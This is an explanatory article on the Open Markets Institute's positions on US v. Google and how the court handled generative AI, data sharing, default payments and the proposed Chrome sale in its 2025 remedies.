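# The Open Markets Institute on generative AI and the remedies in US v. Google (search)

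## The Google search case and the Open Markets Institute

*United States v. Google* is an antitrust case about internet search. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and on 5 August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. After separate proceedings, he decided on the remedy, meaning what Google must do or give up as a result, in September 2025. An appeal followed in 2026. Over those six years, people began routinely using chatbots such as ChatGPT to look things up, and the case expanded from browsers and phones to include artificial intelligence. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington, has argued since the 2024 ruling that the courts should break up parts of Google and stop it from extending its power in search to generative AI, the technology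 behind those chatbots.

### The complaint and the ruling

A general search engine, such as Google or Microsoft's Bing, answers queries from an index of the whole web. Most people reach one through a browser's address bar or a search box on a phone, and somebody has to choose which engine handles those queries. The Justice Department and 11 state attorneys general alleged that Google had used contracts to secure that choice for itself. According to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a note to clients from the law firm Jenner & Block, the plaintiffs objected to agreements that forbade preinstalling any competing search service, and to others that forced device makers to preinstall Google's search apps. Another group of states filed a similar suit, and the court joined the two.

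The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, describes several kinds of contract. Google gave browser developers, chiefly Apple (Safari) and Mozilla (Firefox), a share of its search advertising revenue for making Google the default search engine. Makers of Android phones, such as Samsung and Motorola, could install the Google Play Store only if they also preloaded Google Search and Google's browser, Chrome, which defaults to Google Search. Google also paid phone makers and wireless carriers a share of revenue for preinstalling its search at particular points on the device, and some of these agreements barred them from preinstalling or promoting a rival.

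Mehta wrote in his ruling that Google paid Apple about $20 billion for 2022. He put Google's 2021 spending on default status across all its partners at $26.3 billion, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the ruling.

Having a monopoly is legal under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on monopolies, unless the company gained or kept its monopoly power through exclusionary conduct. A plaintiff has to prove both the power and the conduct. After a nine-week trial without a jury, Mehta found both in two markets. The first was general search services, where Google had a share of more than 89%. Google had proposed a much wider market for "query responses" that included sites like Expedia and Yelp, but Mehta rejected it because such sites answer only some of the questions that people put to a general search engine. The second was general search text ads, the written advertisements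 on a results page. Google held nearly 90% of that market, and advertisers did not move elsewhere when it raised prices.

Mehta ruled against the plaintiffs on some points. He found that Google lacked monopoly power in the broader market for search advertising, which includes ads on specialised search sites and social media. He also rejected the states' claim that Google had unlawfully kept Bing out of one of its tools for advertisers.

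### How a default shuts out rivals

These contracts don't stop users from switching to another search engine, and Google relied heavily on that fact at trial. The harm Mehta found results from a chain of smaller effects.

Most people keep the default search engine. According to Justice Department figures that Google did not contest, half of all US search queries run through default access points covered by Google's contracts, so rivals receive far fewer queries than they otherwise might. Search engines use data on which results people click and which they skip to improve their rankings. An engine with few queries therefore improves more slowly and attracts fewer users, which leads to fewer advertisers and less revenue. When the default on a popular phone next comes up for negotiation, the rival has a weaker product and less money to offer, while Google can pay with the advertising revenue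 that its previous defaults brought in.

An Apple executive testified at trial that there was "no price" Microsoft could offer that would persuade Apple to preload Bing. Google argued that it had won the contract in a fair competition, but Mehta concluded that if no rival could win at any price, there was no real competition for it. He also found that the arrangements had discouraged investment by smaller search companies and by the venture capitalists who might have backed them, and that the revenue share may have helped dissuade Apple from building its own search engine.

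He found the Android agreements exclusive in practice, even though phone makers were formally free to install rival search apps alongside Google's. Manufacturers regard the Play Store as essential, so they accept the Google search apps that come with it, and they do not want to clutter a phone with several apps that do the same job.

Google's best argument was that the quality of its search engine would keep most users even without the contracts, so the contracts could not be what held rivals back. Mehta accepted part of the premise, writing that Google "has long been the best search engine". But he held that, under the leading precedent, the 2001 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington in *United States v. Microsoft*, plaintiffs can prove that exclusive contracts hold rivals back by showing how much of the market the contracts cover. They do not have to reconstruct what users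 would have done without them. That was enough for liability, but it left open how much of Google's 89% share the contracts explain. This is hard to measure because part of Google's advantage in quality comes from the data that the defaults bring in.

Generative AI played little part in the liability trial or the 2024 ruling. Google cited AI and new entrants as evidence that the barriers to entering search were low, but Mehta rejected the argument because neither seemed likely to take significant business from Google in the foreseeable future. The journalist Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, counted two mentions of ChatGPT in the 286-page decision and none of OpenAI, the company that makes it. Mehta later wrote that no witness at the liability trial had described GenAI products, his term for chatbots and similar assistants, as a near-term threat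 to general search engines. By September 2025 he saw them as central to the case. But he had not found in 2024 that Google broke the law in AI, so any argument for extending the remedy to AI has to rest on the violation in search.

### What a remedy is for

When the remedies trial opened in April 2025, the Justice Department drew four aims for a remedy from the *Microsoft* decision, according to *US v. Google Remedies Day 1* (2025), a report by the American Economic Liberties Project, another anti-monopoly group. A remedy should free the market from the unlawful conduct, end the monopoly, deny the company the fruits of its violation, and remove any practices likely to produce a monopoly again. The department counted users, data, scale and money among the fruits of Google's violation.

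A court can pursue those aims in two ways. A conduct remedy, such as a ban on exclusive contracts, governs how a company behaves without changing what it owns. A structural remedy changes what the company owns, mainly by forcing it to sell a business. Conduct remedies are less disruptive, but someone has to monitor compliance for years, and the company still has an incentive to evade them. A sale needs less monitoring afterwards, but it is hard to undo and can destroy real efficiencies if the parts worked better together.

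The Congressional Research Service described a range of possible remedies in August 2024. The narrowest was an order against exclusive contracts, the remedy in an earlier exclusive dealing case against Dentsply, a maker of dental supplies. A broader order could require Google to share search data with rivals. That could help them improve, but it might also encourage them to free-ride on Google's work and would be difficult for a court to administer. The broadest option was a forced sale of Chrome, the Android operating system, or both.

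The four aims call for remedies of different severity. The main reason for seeking more than a ban on exclusive contracts is that a ban would stop the unlawful conduct but leave Google with the users and data it had already gathered, and so with much of its lead. The main legal obstacle to a breakup also comes from *Microsoft*. To find a company liable, a court need only find its conduct "reasonably capable of contributing significantly" to its monopoly power. The appeals court said that before breaking up the company, a court should look for a "significant causal connection" between the conduct and that power, and should simply forbid the conduct if it finds none. The Congressional Research Service thought that Mehta's praise for Google's search engine might make him doubt that the case met this higher standard. The question of whether Google would have dominated anyway, on which it had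 lost at the liability stage, was therefore going to come up again. The Justice Department nonetheless asked for a sale of Chrome, with the Open Markets Institute's support.

### The Open Markets Institute

The Open Markets Institute describes its purpose as helping people "relearn how to use competition policy to build stronger democracies". It publishes research and journalism, testifies to legislatures and files amicus briefs, which are written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. It has been independent since September 2017, after its team spent eight years as a programme at New America, a larger Washington think tank.

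The institute's dispute with Google predates the search case. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, says the split from New America came after Barry Lynn, who led the programme, praised a European Union fine on Google, then a major funder of New America. Courtney Radsch, who directs the institute's work on the news media, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that New America had fired Lynn, and presented the episode as typical of how technology giants use money to intimidate. New America denied at the time that Google had any part in the decision.

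The institute's disagreement with mainstream antitrust is older still. Since about the 1980s, US courts and agencies have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct by its effect on consumers, usually through price, output and quality. Lynn (2017), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard in Antitrust*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, traced the standard to Robert Bork's 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, which argued that enforcers should promote consumer welfare mainly by promoting business efficiency. Lynn thinks this is far too narrow. In *Competition Policy for the Twenty-First Century*, Lynn (2021) told the same subcommittee that political economy is about how people compete with and exercise power over one another. He wants antitrust law to protect liberty and democracy as well as consumers' finances. The institute favours bright-line rules, which prohibit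 certain conduct outright, over case-by-case weighing of economic effects.

Defenders of the standard reply that it gives courts something they can measure. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2018), a technology policy think tank, called the alternative vague, hard to enforce and full of conflicting goals, and warned that shielding small firms from legitimate competition would slow growth. The search case does not settle this dispute. Mehta found higher prices and lower quality in text ads, harms that a follower of Bork can recognise, and the Congressional Research Service described the theories in the case as fairly traditional. The court did not need to adopt the institute's philosophy to reach a ruling the institute could welcome.

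The institute says that it accepts no corporate sponsorship and is funded by foundations and individual donors. Its *Funders and Supporters* (2021) lists the Knight Foundation among its largest donors, with the Hewlett, Nathan Cummings and Kauffman foundations a tier or two below. It also lists four donors who asked to stay anonymous, one of whom gave $1 million or more. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* grant gives the institute $715,000 for the two years to September 2026. The institute is small. Its *Open Markets Institute* profile in Impala's database of non-profits shows revenue of $2.9 million in 2024 against an operating budget of $3.9 million.

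One recent source of money fits a little awkwardly with the rule. In March 2026 the Open Markets Institute thanked the Proton Foundation for including it in a 2025 fundraiser. The foundation is the main shareholder of Proton, which sells encrypted email and competes with Google's Gmail. According to TechRadar's *Proton's Lifetime account raffle raises $1.27 million for digital rights advocates*, ten groups benefited, and most of the money came from more than 50,000 people who bought raffle tickets, with $200,000 from the foundation's reserves. This differs from corporate sponsorship, but it does link the institute to a rival of Google.

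Much of the institute's work on the case has come from its Center for Journalism & Liberty (CJL), founded in 2019 to defend an independent and well-funded press. In 2026 it became the Center for Media and Digital Governance, a name meant to cover AI and cloud computing, as the Open Markets Institute announced in *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now*. The center's focus on the press explains much of what the institute later asked for, since news publishers depend on Google for readers and Google's AI products draw on what publishers write.

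Lynn is the institute's executive director. Radsch, a journalist and researcher, has run CJL since June 2023, and Karina Montoya, a program manager at CJL, has written about the remedies trial in detail. The institute lists Sandeep Vaheesan as its legal director. Tara Pincock, its policy counsel, was a lead attorney for a coalition of states in three antitrust cases against Google, according to the institute's *Tara Pincock* page. In an article of 27 August 2024, listed on Project Syndicate's *Tara Pincock* page, she argued that the ruling's impact would depend on the remedies.

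The institute had first responded in a statement, *Judge Confirms Google Violated Antitrust Law by Monopolizing Online Search*. Lynn called the ruling a "historic win" and said that Google had amassed "near-total control" over how people share reliable news and information, a much bigger claim than a monopoly in search and text ads. Radsch said that the decision showed how uneven the playing field was for news publishers, and urged lawmakers to pass bills in California and in Congress to strengthen publishers' position. Mehta had not ruled on a market for publishers' dealings with Google, so here too the institute was interpreting the decision in light of its own wider concerns.

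Lynn mentioned AI only at the end. He said that if the country rebuilt its antitrust authorities and enforced its existing rules, it could begin to undo the damage the big technology companies had done and "prevent further harm in the next phase of technological change with AI". He did not yet say what the court should order.

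## What Open Markets asked for, November 2024 to June 2025

CJL set out the institute's demands in a letter to the Justice Department on 19 November 2024. The department had published an outline of possible remedies in October, which covered AI search and suggested that Google might have to split off Chrome or Android, as Meyer reported in *The U.S. wants to stop Google from monopolizing the nascent AI search market* (2024). The department filed its first full proposal the day after CJL wrote, so the letter probably had little effect on it. The letter shows how much further the institute wanted to go than the department did.

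### The letter

*The Center for Journalism & Liberty at Open Markets Urges DOJ to...* (2024), the Open Markets Institute's summary of the letter, lists five demands. The first is that Google sell Chrome, Android and the Play Store, whose new owners would have less reason to favour Google's search engine.

The second demand concerned the use of search data in AI. CJL argued that Google had built a "data monopoly", partly from copyrighted and private material, and was using it to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build AI products. CJL said Google was also using it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant web pages when a user asks a question and the model writes an answer from them, which engineers call grounding the answer.

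CJL also wanted an opt-in rule, which would require Google to get publishers' consent before training AI on their work, and a ban on retaliating against those who refused, for instance by demoting them in search rankings. An opt-out rule would let Google use the work of any publisher that does nothing. That matters most for small publishers and individual writers, who are the least likely to find and change a technical setting.

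The fourth demand was about Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP), a stripped-down page format that Google promoted for fast loading on phones. CJL considered AMP harmful to publishers and asked for a ban on making those who resist such formats less visible in search.

CJL's last and harshest demand was that Google destroy algorithms and AI models trained on data it had obtained through monopolistic practices. This is a form of disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up what it gained unlawfully. Here, that gain is hard to trace. Mehta's findings support the idea that exclusive contracts brought Google extra queries and clicks, but Google would have copied text from websites even without those contracts. Destroying a model trained on both kinds of data would take away lawful gains along with unlawful ones.

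### The department's two proposals

The department and the states revised their proposal on 7 March 2025, when the Department of Justice filed its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). By then the Trump administration had taken over the case from the Biden administration. The table compares the main demands.

| Issue | CJL's letter | Department, November 2024 | Department, March 2025 |
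|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Sell | Sell | Sell |
| Android and the Play Store | Sell both | Sell Android as a fallback | Sell Android if competition has not increased in five years |
| Google's stakes in AI companies | Not among the five demands | Sell existing stakes; no new ones | Give notice before investing |
| Publishers' content in AI | Opt-in | Opt-out from training, RAG and AI Overviews | Opt-out from training |
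| Google's search data | Destroy models trained on improperly obtained data | Share data with rivals | Share data with rivals |

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results.

In the Open Markets Institute's *CJL Weighs in on the DOJ's Final Proposed Remedies for Google Search Monopoly*, Radsch welcomed the first proposal for its "forward-looking approach" to AI. She thought licensing Google's search index and giving advertisers more control over their spending could also help news publishers.

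Her response in March, in the Open Markets Institute's *Trump DOJ Advances Google Chrome Divestiture Remedy*, was more mixed. She was pleased that the department still sought the sale of Chrome and relieved that the trial would still examine AI. She also accepted the notice requirement for AI investments as a useful supplement to the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large mergers to the government in advance. But she regretted that the department had not sought an opt-in rule or "more aggressive disgorgement".

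Montoya (2025), in *The Corner Newsletter*, saw a tactical benefit in the Justice Department's decision to drop its proposed ban on AI investments, because Google would find it harder to argue that the department's main aim was to harm the company. The decision also had a practical effect on Google's stake of at least 10% in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since the November proposal would have put that stake at risk.

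Montoya read the revision as good news for publishers. The department had extended its proposed ban on exclusive content deals to existing agreements, and she wrote that it had also "upheld and expanded" the opt-out, which she said would cover AI Overviews. But in a footnote to its *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025), the Department of Justice explained that the November opt-out had covered RAG and AI-generated content such as AI Overviews, while the March version covered only search indexing and AI training. An AI summary can draw on a news story outside the model's training data, so the narrower March opt-out protected publishers less than the institute's reaction suggested.

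The department changed its mind again after hearing the evidence, and in May it supported restoring the opt-out from RAG. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, had asked for this in an amicus brief that month. It pointed out that other AI search companies have to negotiate for publishers' content, and argued that Google had an unfair advantage because of its monopoly.

Chamber of Progress, one of the critics of the proposals, objected in *DOJ's Kanter Goes For Broke With "Fantastical" Google Antitrust Remedies* that a Chrome sale and AI opt-outs had no connection to the original complaint. The group receives funding from Google, but it identified a real weakness, since the 2024 ruling had not dealt with Google's treatment of publishers.

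### How the syndication licence would work

Both proposals would have made Google supply rivals with search results. Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the institute, had suggested a similar remedy years before the trial, according to Montoya.

To qualify, a company would have to show that it planned to invest and compete in search. It could then forward its users' queries to Google through an API, a channel by which one program requests data from another. Google would return results at marginal cost, roughly the extra cost of answering each query. The company could reorder the results, present them in its own way and use them to fill gaps in its own. It could also show Google's text ads, on financial terms no worse than those Google gives its other partners. Tim Cowen, a lawyer who works for competitors of Google, compared the arrangement to telecoms rules that give retail phone companies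 wholesale access to a network.

The department intended access to Google's search results under the licence to taper off during the life of the judgment, so that a rival would gradually have to replace them with its own. To help with that, Google would share information about each page in its index, such as how often it crawls the page, whether the page duplicates another, and the page's scores for quality, spam and popularity. Google would also share data on how people had used its search results. Rivals would still need to crawl the web and build their own ranking systems.

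Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive of the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that building an index from scratch would cost more than a billion dollars and take many years. With a licence, he said, a new company could start attracting users straight away and reinvest what it earned. Tapering the licence is a sensible answer to the worry about free-riding, although a rival's product would get worse as the licence ran down if the rival had not caught up in time. According to the Department of Justice, Google's own privacy expert agreed that the company could share the data safely, which made privacy less of an obstacle.

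### The evidence on AI

The remedies trial began on 21 April 2025, and closing arguments ended on 30 May. *Analyzing Week One of Google Search's Antitrust Remedies Trial* (Montoya, 2025) focuses on what the testimony revealed about AI. The filings support most of Montoya's account, but some of her conclusions go beyond them.

The department told the court that Google had been paying Samsung "an enormous amount of money" since January to preload the Gemini app. According to the post-trial brief, Samsung received fixed monthly payments that depended partly on how much people used Gemini, a bounty when users of premium phones in the United States activated it, and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. Phones had to meet conditions on preinstallation, placement, default status and usage. The payments far exceeded Gemini's subscription revenue, which the department took as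 a sign that Google was buying distribution for the next generation of search.

Montoya wrote that Google was using the same agreements that Mehta had ruled illegal, but the brief makes a weaker claim. Google had considered a contract combining exclusivity for Search, Chrome and Gemini, but it paused the plan after the 2024 ruling. Its deals for Gemini were separate contracts that followed what the department called a "similar playbook". Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified that rival assistants could appear on the same phones. Motorola agreed to preinstall an app from Perplexity, an AI search company, but without default status, and it put Gemini on the home screen, a more prominent position. Google decided to loosen its older contracts only a week before the trial, so it is hard to know how open the market would have been without the litigation.

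The evidence that search helped Google's AI was stronger. Montoya reported that Google had used search data to pretrain the model behind AI Overviews, and that the search index improved the Gemini app. According to the brief, Google later fine-tuned that model on data from search users to make it more factual. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, acknowledged that an assistant has to consult a search index or another search provider to handle commercial queries.

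Montoya concluded that Google's AI business could not have reached its position without the search monopoly. The testimony shows that search gave Google better data and a very large audience. In December 2024, AI Overviews handled almost thirty times as many searches as Perplexity, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). But the testimony doesn't show how good or popular Gemini would have been without the monopoly, and OpenAI had built ChatGPT without one.

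OpenAI did want access to Google's index, however. Nick Turley, its head of product, testified that Google had refused a request to use its search results for grounding ChatGPT, although Meta had access to some of Google's search data for its own AI products. OpenAI was building its own index, but Turley said that even with all of Google's data, it would need at least five years to find out whether it could answer every query from that index. He had a commercial interest in the remedy, and the refusal was not part of the conduct that Mehta had ruled unlawful. But his testimony is good evidence that a leading AI company still needed a search engine, and it explains why syndication mattered for AI as well as for companies like DuckDuckGo.

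The most useful evidence for publishers came from Google's files. In slides from April 2024, Google staff considered letting publishers keep their content out of grounding while still appearing in search, and labelled the idea a "hard red line", as Tobitt reported in *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping as price of appearing in search* (2025). They also recommended against describing an existing control as an opt-out from grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetisation".

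Google offered a setting called Google-Extended, which let publishers keep their work from being used to train Gemini. But Eli Collins, a vice president at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, confirmed in court that Google's search division could still train on that work for use in search. To avoid this, publishers would have to give up all their traffic from Google Search, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025).

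Google argued that AI is integral to how search works, and that publishers could use another setting, "nosnippet", to limit what it displays. Using that setting can reduce a publisher's traffic. Google had said in 2019 that traffic to news publishers fell by 45% in an experiment that cut their listings to a title, a web address and a video thumbnail. This supports CJL's complaint that publishers had little real choice, though it does not tie their predicament to the default contracts. No publisher testified, and Mehta later mentioned this in his decision, as Digiday reported.

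### Should Google have to sell Chrome?

Montoya made the institute's fullest case for selling Chrome in June 2025, while Mehta was considering his decision. She conceded that Chrome "was not at the center of Google's anticompetitive practices", but argued that browsers are where people search, and that Chrome raised barriers for rivals and supplied Google with data. A ban on default payments cannot open up Chrome to other search engines, because Google owns the browser and sets the default itself.

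According to the department's figures, about 50 of every 100 searches in the United States come through defaults covered by Google's contracts, such as the one in Safari on the iPhone. Another 20 come from copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves, and the remaining 30 come by other routes, such as visiting a search engine's website directly. Google receives about 89 of the 100.

A ban on payments would affect the first 50 queries. Tasneem Chipty, the government's economist, estimated that Google would lose about 31 of them if rivals won those defaults. It would presumably keep many of the others because users would switch back. Selling Chrome would affect the 20 queries from downloaded copies, and the department thought at least 7 of them would move to rivals. With both remedies, Google would still have about 51 of its 89 queries. Syndication and data sharing would not move any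 queries directly, but they could help rivals improve enough to keep the users they gained.

By these estimates, the payment ban would shift more than four times as many queries as the sale of Chrome, the remedy that got most of the attention. The figure of 31 is a high estimate because it assumes that rivals would win all the defaults in question. It is also uncertain how many people would stay with a new search engine. In one experiment the Department of Justice cited, 33% of Google users who agreed to try Bing for two weeks chose to keep it.

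Google's main practical objection was that nobody else could run Chrome properly. The browser is built on Chromium, an open-source project whose code also underlies Microsoft Edge, Brave and many other browsers. Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome at Google, testified that Google writes about 90% of that code. If a new owner neglected the work, those other browsers could suffer too. Google also raised security concerns, since Chrome depends on Google services such as Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous websites.

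Montoya replied that Google had integrated its products to make them hard to separate. She noted that Google Search had existed for a decade before Chrome, and that the first version of Chrome, in 2008, used a browser engine built by Apple. This shows that Google can manage without Chrome, but it is harder to establish whether Chrome can manage without Google. Her argument on security relied largely on Chrome's poor privacy record, including a settlement that required Google to delete data from 136 million people who had used its "incognito" mode. That is a fair criticism of Google as an owner, but protecting users from advertisers' tracking is different from fixing flaws that hackers could exploit.

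The technical evidence is a better answer to Google. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who testified for the government, said Google had designed Chrome so that engineers could separate it from the company's servers. He found that Chrome did not have an unusual number of connections to those servers compared with similar software, and that a new owner could keep using some of Google's services after a sale.

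Rescorla and Cooper (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Technical Feasibility of Divesting Google Chrome*, a study for the Knight-Georgetown Institute published after the trial. They asked whether a new owner could give Chrome's four billion users a competitive browser, even if it differed from the one Google would have made. Edge and Brave already compete without Google's internal systems, but they still benefit from Google's work on Chromium. Rescorla and Cooper therefore also pointed to Apple and Mozilla, which maintain their own browser engines with far fewer resources than Google.

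They concluded that a sale is feasible if the court orders Google to help with the transition, keeps it out of the browser market for at least five to ten years, and puts Chromium under new governance. The new owner would also need to keep or recruit enough browser engineers. Eric Rescorla was chief technology officer of Firefox for five years, so he knows the subject well but comes from a competitor. The study is also not fully independent of the institute, because the Knight Foundation supports both organisations and the study leaves the business case to earlier work, including an article by Montoya.

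Finding a buyer seemed easier, since OpenAI, Perplexity and Yahoo all told the court they would be interested, although Perplexity published a blog post opposing a breakup the day it testified. The department said Google's Chrome staff would move to the new owner, and a lawyer for the states ruled out Microsoft as a buyer because it already owns Bing. The new owner could make any search engine the default, including Google's, but could not accept payment from Google for doing so. Yahoo said it would install its own search engine. That would help a rival to Google, but Chrome would still belong to a company that used it to promote its own product.

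Montoya's historical model was AT&T, which had a 90% share of phone service and also owned a dominant equipment maker. She credited its breakup in the 1980s with a wider range of patents and the growth of cellular networks. She also cited the company's six months of detailed planning to argue that courts need not settle every practical question before ordering a sale. The precedent shows that a very large technology company can survive separation. But AT&T agreed to its breakup in a settlement, so the government never had to win a contested order. Chrome also differs from AT&T's local networks. Long-distance rivals had to connect through those networks to reach customers, whereas people can already use other search engines in Chrome, and Google would keep its whole search business after a sale.

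The legal objection was harder to overcome than the practical one. Google (2025) argued in its post-trial brief that the plaintiffs had not shown the causal connection their remedies required, and that the evidence supported only an order against the exclusionary conduct itself. The Department of Justice replied that the law requires a significant connection, not proof that Google would have lost its monopoly without the contracts. It also quoted Mehta's finding that Chrome's popularity "compounds the effect" of the default agreements. But the 20% of searches that came from downloaded copies of Chrome reached Google without any of the contracts he had ruled unlawful.

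## The September 2025 decision and Open Markets' objections

Mehta announced his remedy in *United States v. Google LLC* on 2 September 2025, in a 230-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He accepted Google's proposals with some changes, adopted part of the plaintiffs' plan, and refused to break up the company. The two sides could not agree on how to word the order, so he chose between their drafts, provision by provision. He issued the *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December, with a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explaining his choices.

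### What Google has to do

The final judgment lets Google keep paying to be the default search engine but bars it from paying for exclusivity. Google cannot withhold the Play Store, or any other app, from phone makers that decline to install Search, Chrome or Gemini. It also cannot require phone makers or wireless carriers to reject a rival's search engine, browser or AI assistant as a condition of payment. Partners can also mix defaults, so Apple, for example, could keep Google as the default in Safari on the iPhone and choose another search engine for the Mac without losing the iPhone payment.

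Agreements covering defaults and preinstallation must end within a year. Google wanted to sign longer contracts that partners could leave annually. The plaintiffs feared that Google would discourage partners from leaving, such as by raising its payments each year, and Mehta agreed that the contracts should expire.

Google also asked for looser rules on Gemini, arguing that it had no monopoly in AI and that the 2024 ruling had not covered the app. Its draft would have let it offer Google Maps only to companies that also distributed Gemini. Mehta refused because this would have let Google repeat its illegal conduct with a new product. The Open Markets Institute had wanted the remedy to cover AI from the start, and the judge gave it much of what it wanted on contracts.

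The judgment also requires Google to share data and search results with rivals, on narrower terms than the plaintiffs proposed.

| | Plaintiffs' proposal | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Regular disclosures, including scores for quality and popularity | One disclosure, without those scores |
| Data on users' searches | Regular disclosures, including data used to train generative AI | At least two disclosures, without the data used to train generative AI |
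| Data on search ads | Share with rivals | No sharing |
| Syndicated search results | Ten years, at marginal cost | Five years, at market rates, for up to 40% of a rival's US queries in the first year |
| Length of the judgment | Up to ten years | Six years |

Mehta based the data-sharing remedy on the extra queries and accompanying click data that Google had gained through its illegal contracts. In an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing over one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Mehta therefore ordered Google to share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, which should help rivals most with rare queries. He left out Google's algorithms and many of its scores, which come largely from its own engineering.

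Rivals also get a list of the web pages in Google's index. It shows when Google first found each page, when it last visited, and whether it considers the page spam. Rivals still have to crawl the web themselves, as they would have under the plaintiffs' plan.

The 40% cap is based on testimony that a new search engine could learn to answer about 80% of queries fairly quickly. Mehta expected rivals to need Google mainly for the remaining 20% or so, but he doubled the allowance because the evidence did not show exactly which queries were hard. The cap will fall over the five years.

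On price, Judge Mehta followed an amicus brief from Brave, a small company that makes a browser and has built its own search index. Brave argued that selling Google's results at marginal cost would attract companies that merely put their own name on them. Results at that price would also undercut Brave, which sells search results too. The plaintiffs' version could therefore have hurt one of the few independent search engines in the United States.

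AI companies gained less from the rulings on data than from those on contracts. Google does not have to share the user data it uses to train Gemini models, because Mehta saw little evidence that this data had made Gemini better than its rivals. Google also does not have to syndicate FastSearch, a faster but less reliable form of search that it uses to ground AI answers. Mehta thought FastSearch would do little for search engines, and the plaintiffs had not asked him to guarantee rivals access to the cloud service through which Google supplies it. AI companies can license Google's ordinary search results instead.

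To do so, a company has to become a qualified competitor. It must meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security, and plan to compete "in or with" the search markets. Mehta added the words "or with" so that companies like OpenAI would clearly be eligible, even if their chatbots are not search engines. The plaintiffs decide who qualifies, and each company has to show every year that it still does.

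A technical committee of five experts advises the plaintiffs and monitors Google. Google pays for the committee's work and must give it access to source code. The plaintiffs choose two members, Google chooses one, and a majority of those three selects the other two. Mehta set the six-year term to begin in February 2026 and expected that setting up the committee and the data-sharing procedures would take about a year.

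### AI and the payments for defaults

Google accepted that the court could restrict how it distributes Gemini. But it argued that the remedy should not otherwise extend to AI, because GenAI products were outside the markets it had monopolised. In response, Mehta relied on a 2002 ruling on the remedy in the *Microsoft* case. The judge in that case had extended the remedy to new technologies that could do a similar job to the software Microsoft had suppressed, and that had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market.

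Mehta found that chatbots met this test because they answer many of the same questions as search engines. He relied partly on testimony from Eddy Cue, the executive responsible for Apple's dealings with Google. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Cue thought AI companies had a better chance than existing search engines of competing with Google for the Safari default.

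The growth of AI therefore justified a broader remedy. But it also helped persuade Mehta to let Google keep paying for defaults.

He accepted much of the case for banning those payments. They give Apple and others a strong reason not to change search engines, and a ban might open the market to rivals. But he worried that browser developers and phone makers might keep Google as the default anyway, because their customers prefer it. Google would then get the same searches without paying for them, saving tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. If these companies switched to a rival, they would probably earn less, since many users would go back to Google and rivals would no longer have to bid against it. Economists for both sides thought payments could fall, at least at first.

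Mozilla feared that losing the revenue could put Firefox out of business. Cue said that Apple would create fewer products and features, and Samsung warned that it might have to raise prices. A weaker Samsung would also mean less competition for Apple. All three companies receive money from Google, so they had good reason to emphasise the dangers.

But the court also had independent evidence from a study by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which modelled what would happen if Bing became the default on desktop browsers. In the model, Google's market share fell significantly, but users were considerably worse off overall because many inattentive people stayed with a search engine they liked less. The government estimated more optimistically that a ban could move about 31% of searches to rivals, but Mehta called this too speculative.

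Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. At the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called search the "biggest no fly zone" for venture capital, but by 2025 AI companies were raising enormous sums, including $40 billion for OpenAI. Their stronger position made continued payments "more palatable" to Mehta, because it gave him hope that Google would not simply outbid a company with a better product.

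That hope is the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI's $40 billion would have covered only about 18 months of default payments at Google's 2021 rate, and OpenAI also had to pay to develop and run its models. Mehta acknowledged that payments would encourage Apple and others to stay with Google and could make the other remedies less effective.

He therefore said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. He also mentioned a milder option, in which Google could pay companies to distribute its search engine but not to make it the default. The plaintiffs had not proposed this, and he had too little evidence to judge how it would work.

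### Why Google kept Chrome and Android

Google had built Chrome lawfully, but this did not rule out a sale. Mehta noted that the Supreme Court had sometimes approved the sale of lawful assets, and he agreed that Chrome's default setting contributes to Google's dominance.

The main obstacle to a breakup was the stricter causation test from *Microsoft*, as the Congressional Research Service had anticipated a year earlier. Mehta found that the illegal contracts had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine, its innovation and its brand. After two trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts to justify a breakup. The plaintiffs also had not shown that the other remedies would fail without a breakup.

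He also thought that a sale did not match the violation. Google had broken the law through contracts with other companies, and it needs no contract to set the default in its own browser, so he wrote that Google had not used Chrome or Android "to effect any illegal restraints". This is accurate for the copies of Chrome that people download themselves. It is less accurate for Android phones, because the unlawful contracts made manufacturers install Chrome in order to get the Play Store. But the judgment now forbids that condition, so a sale was not the only possible remedy. A sale would also have reached far beyond the US market at issue, since more than 80% of Chrome's users live in other countries.

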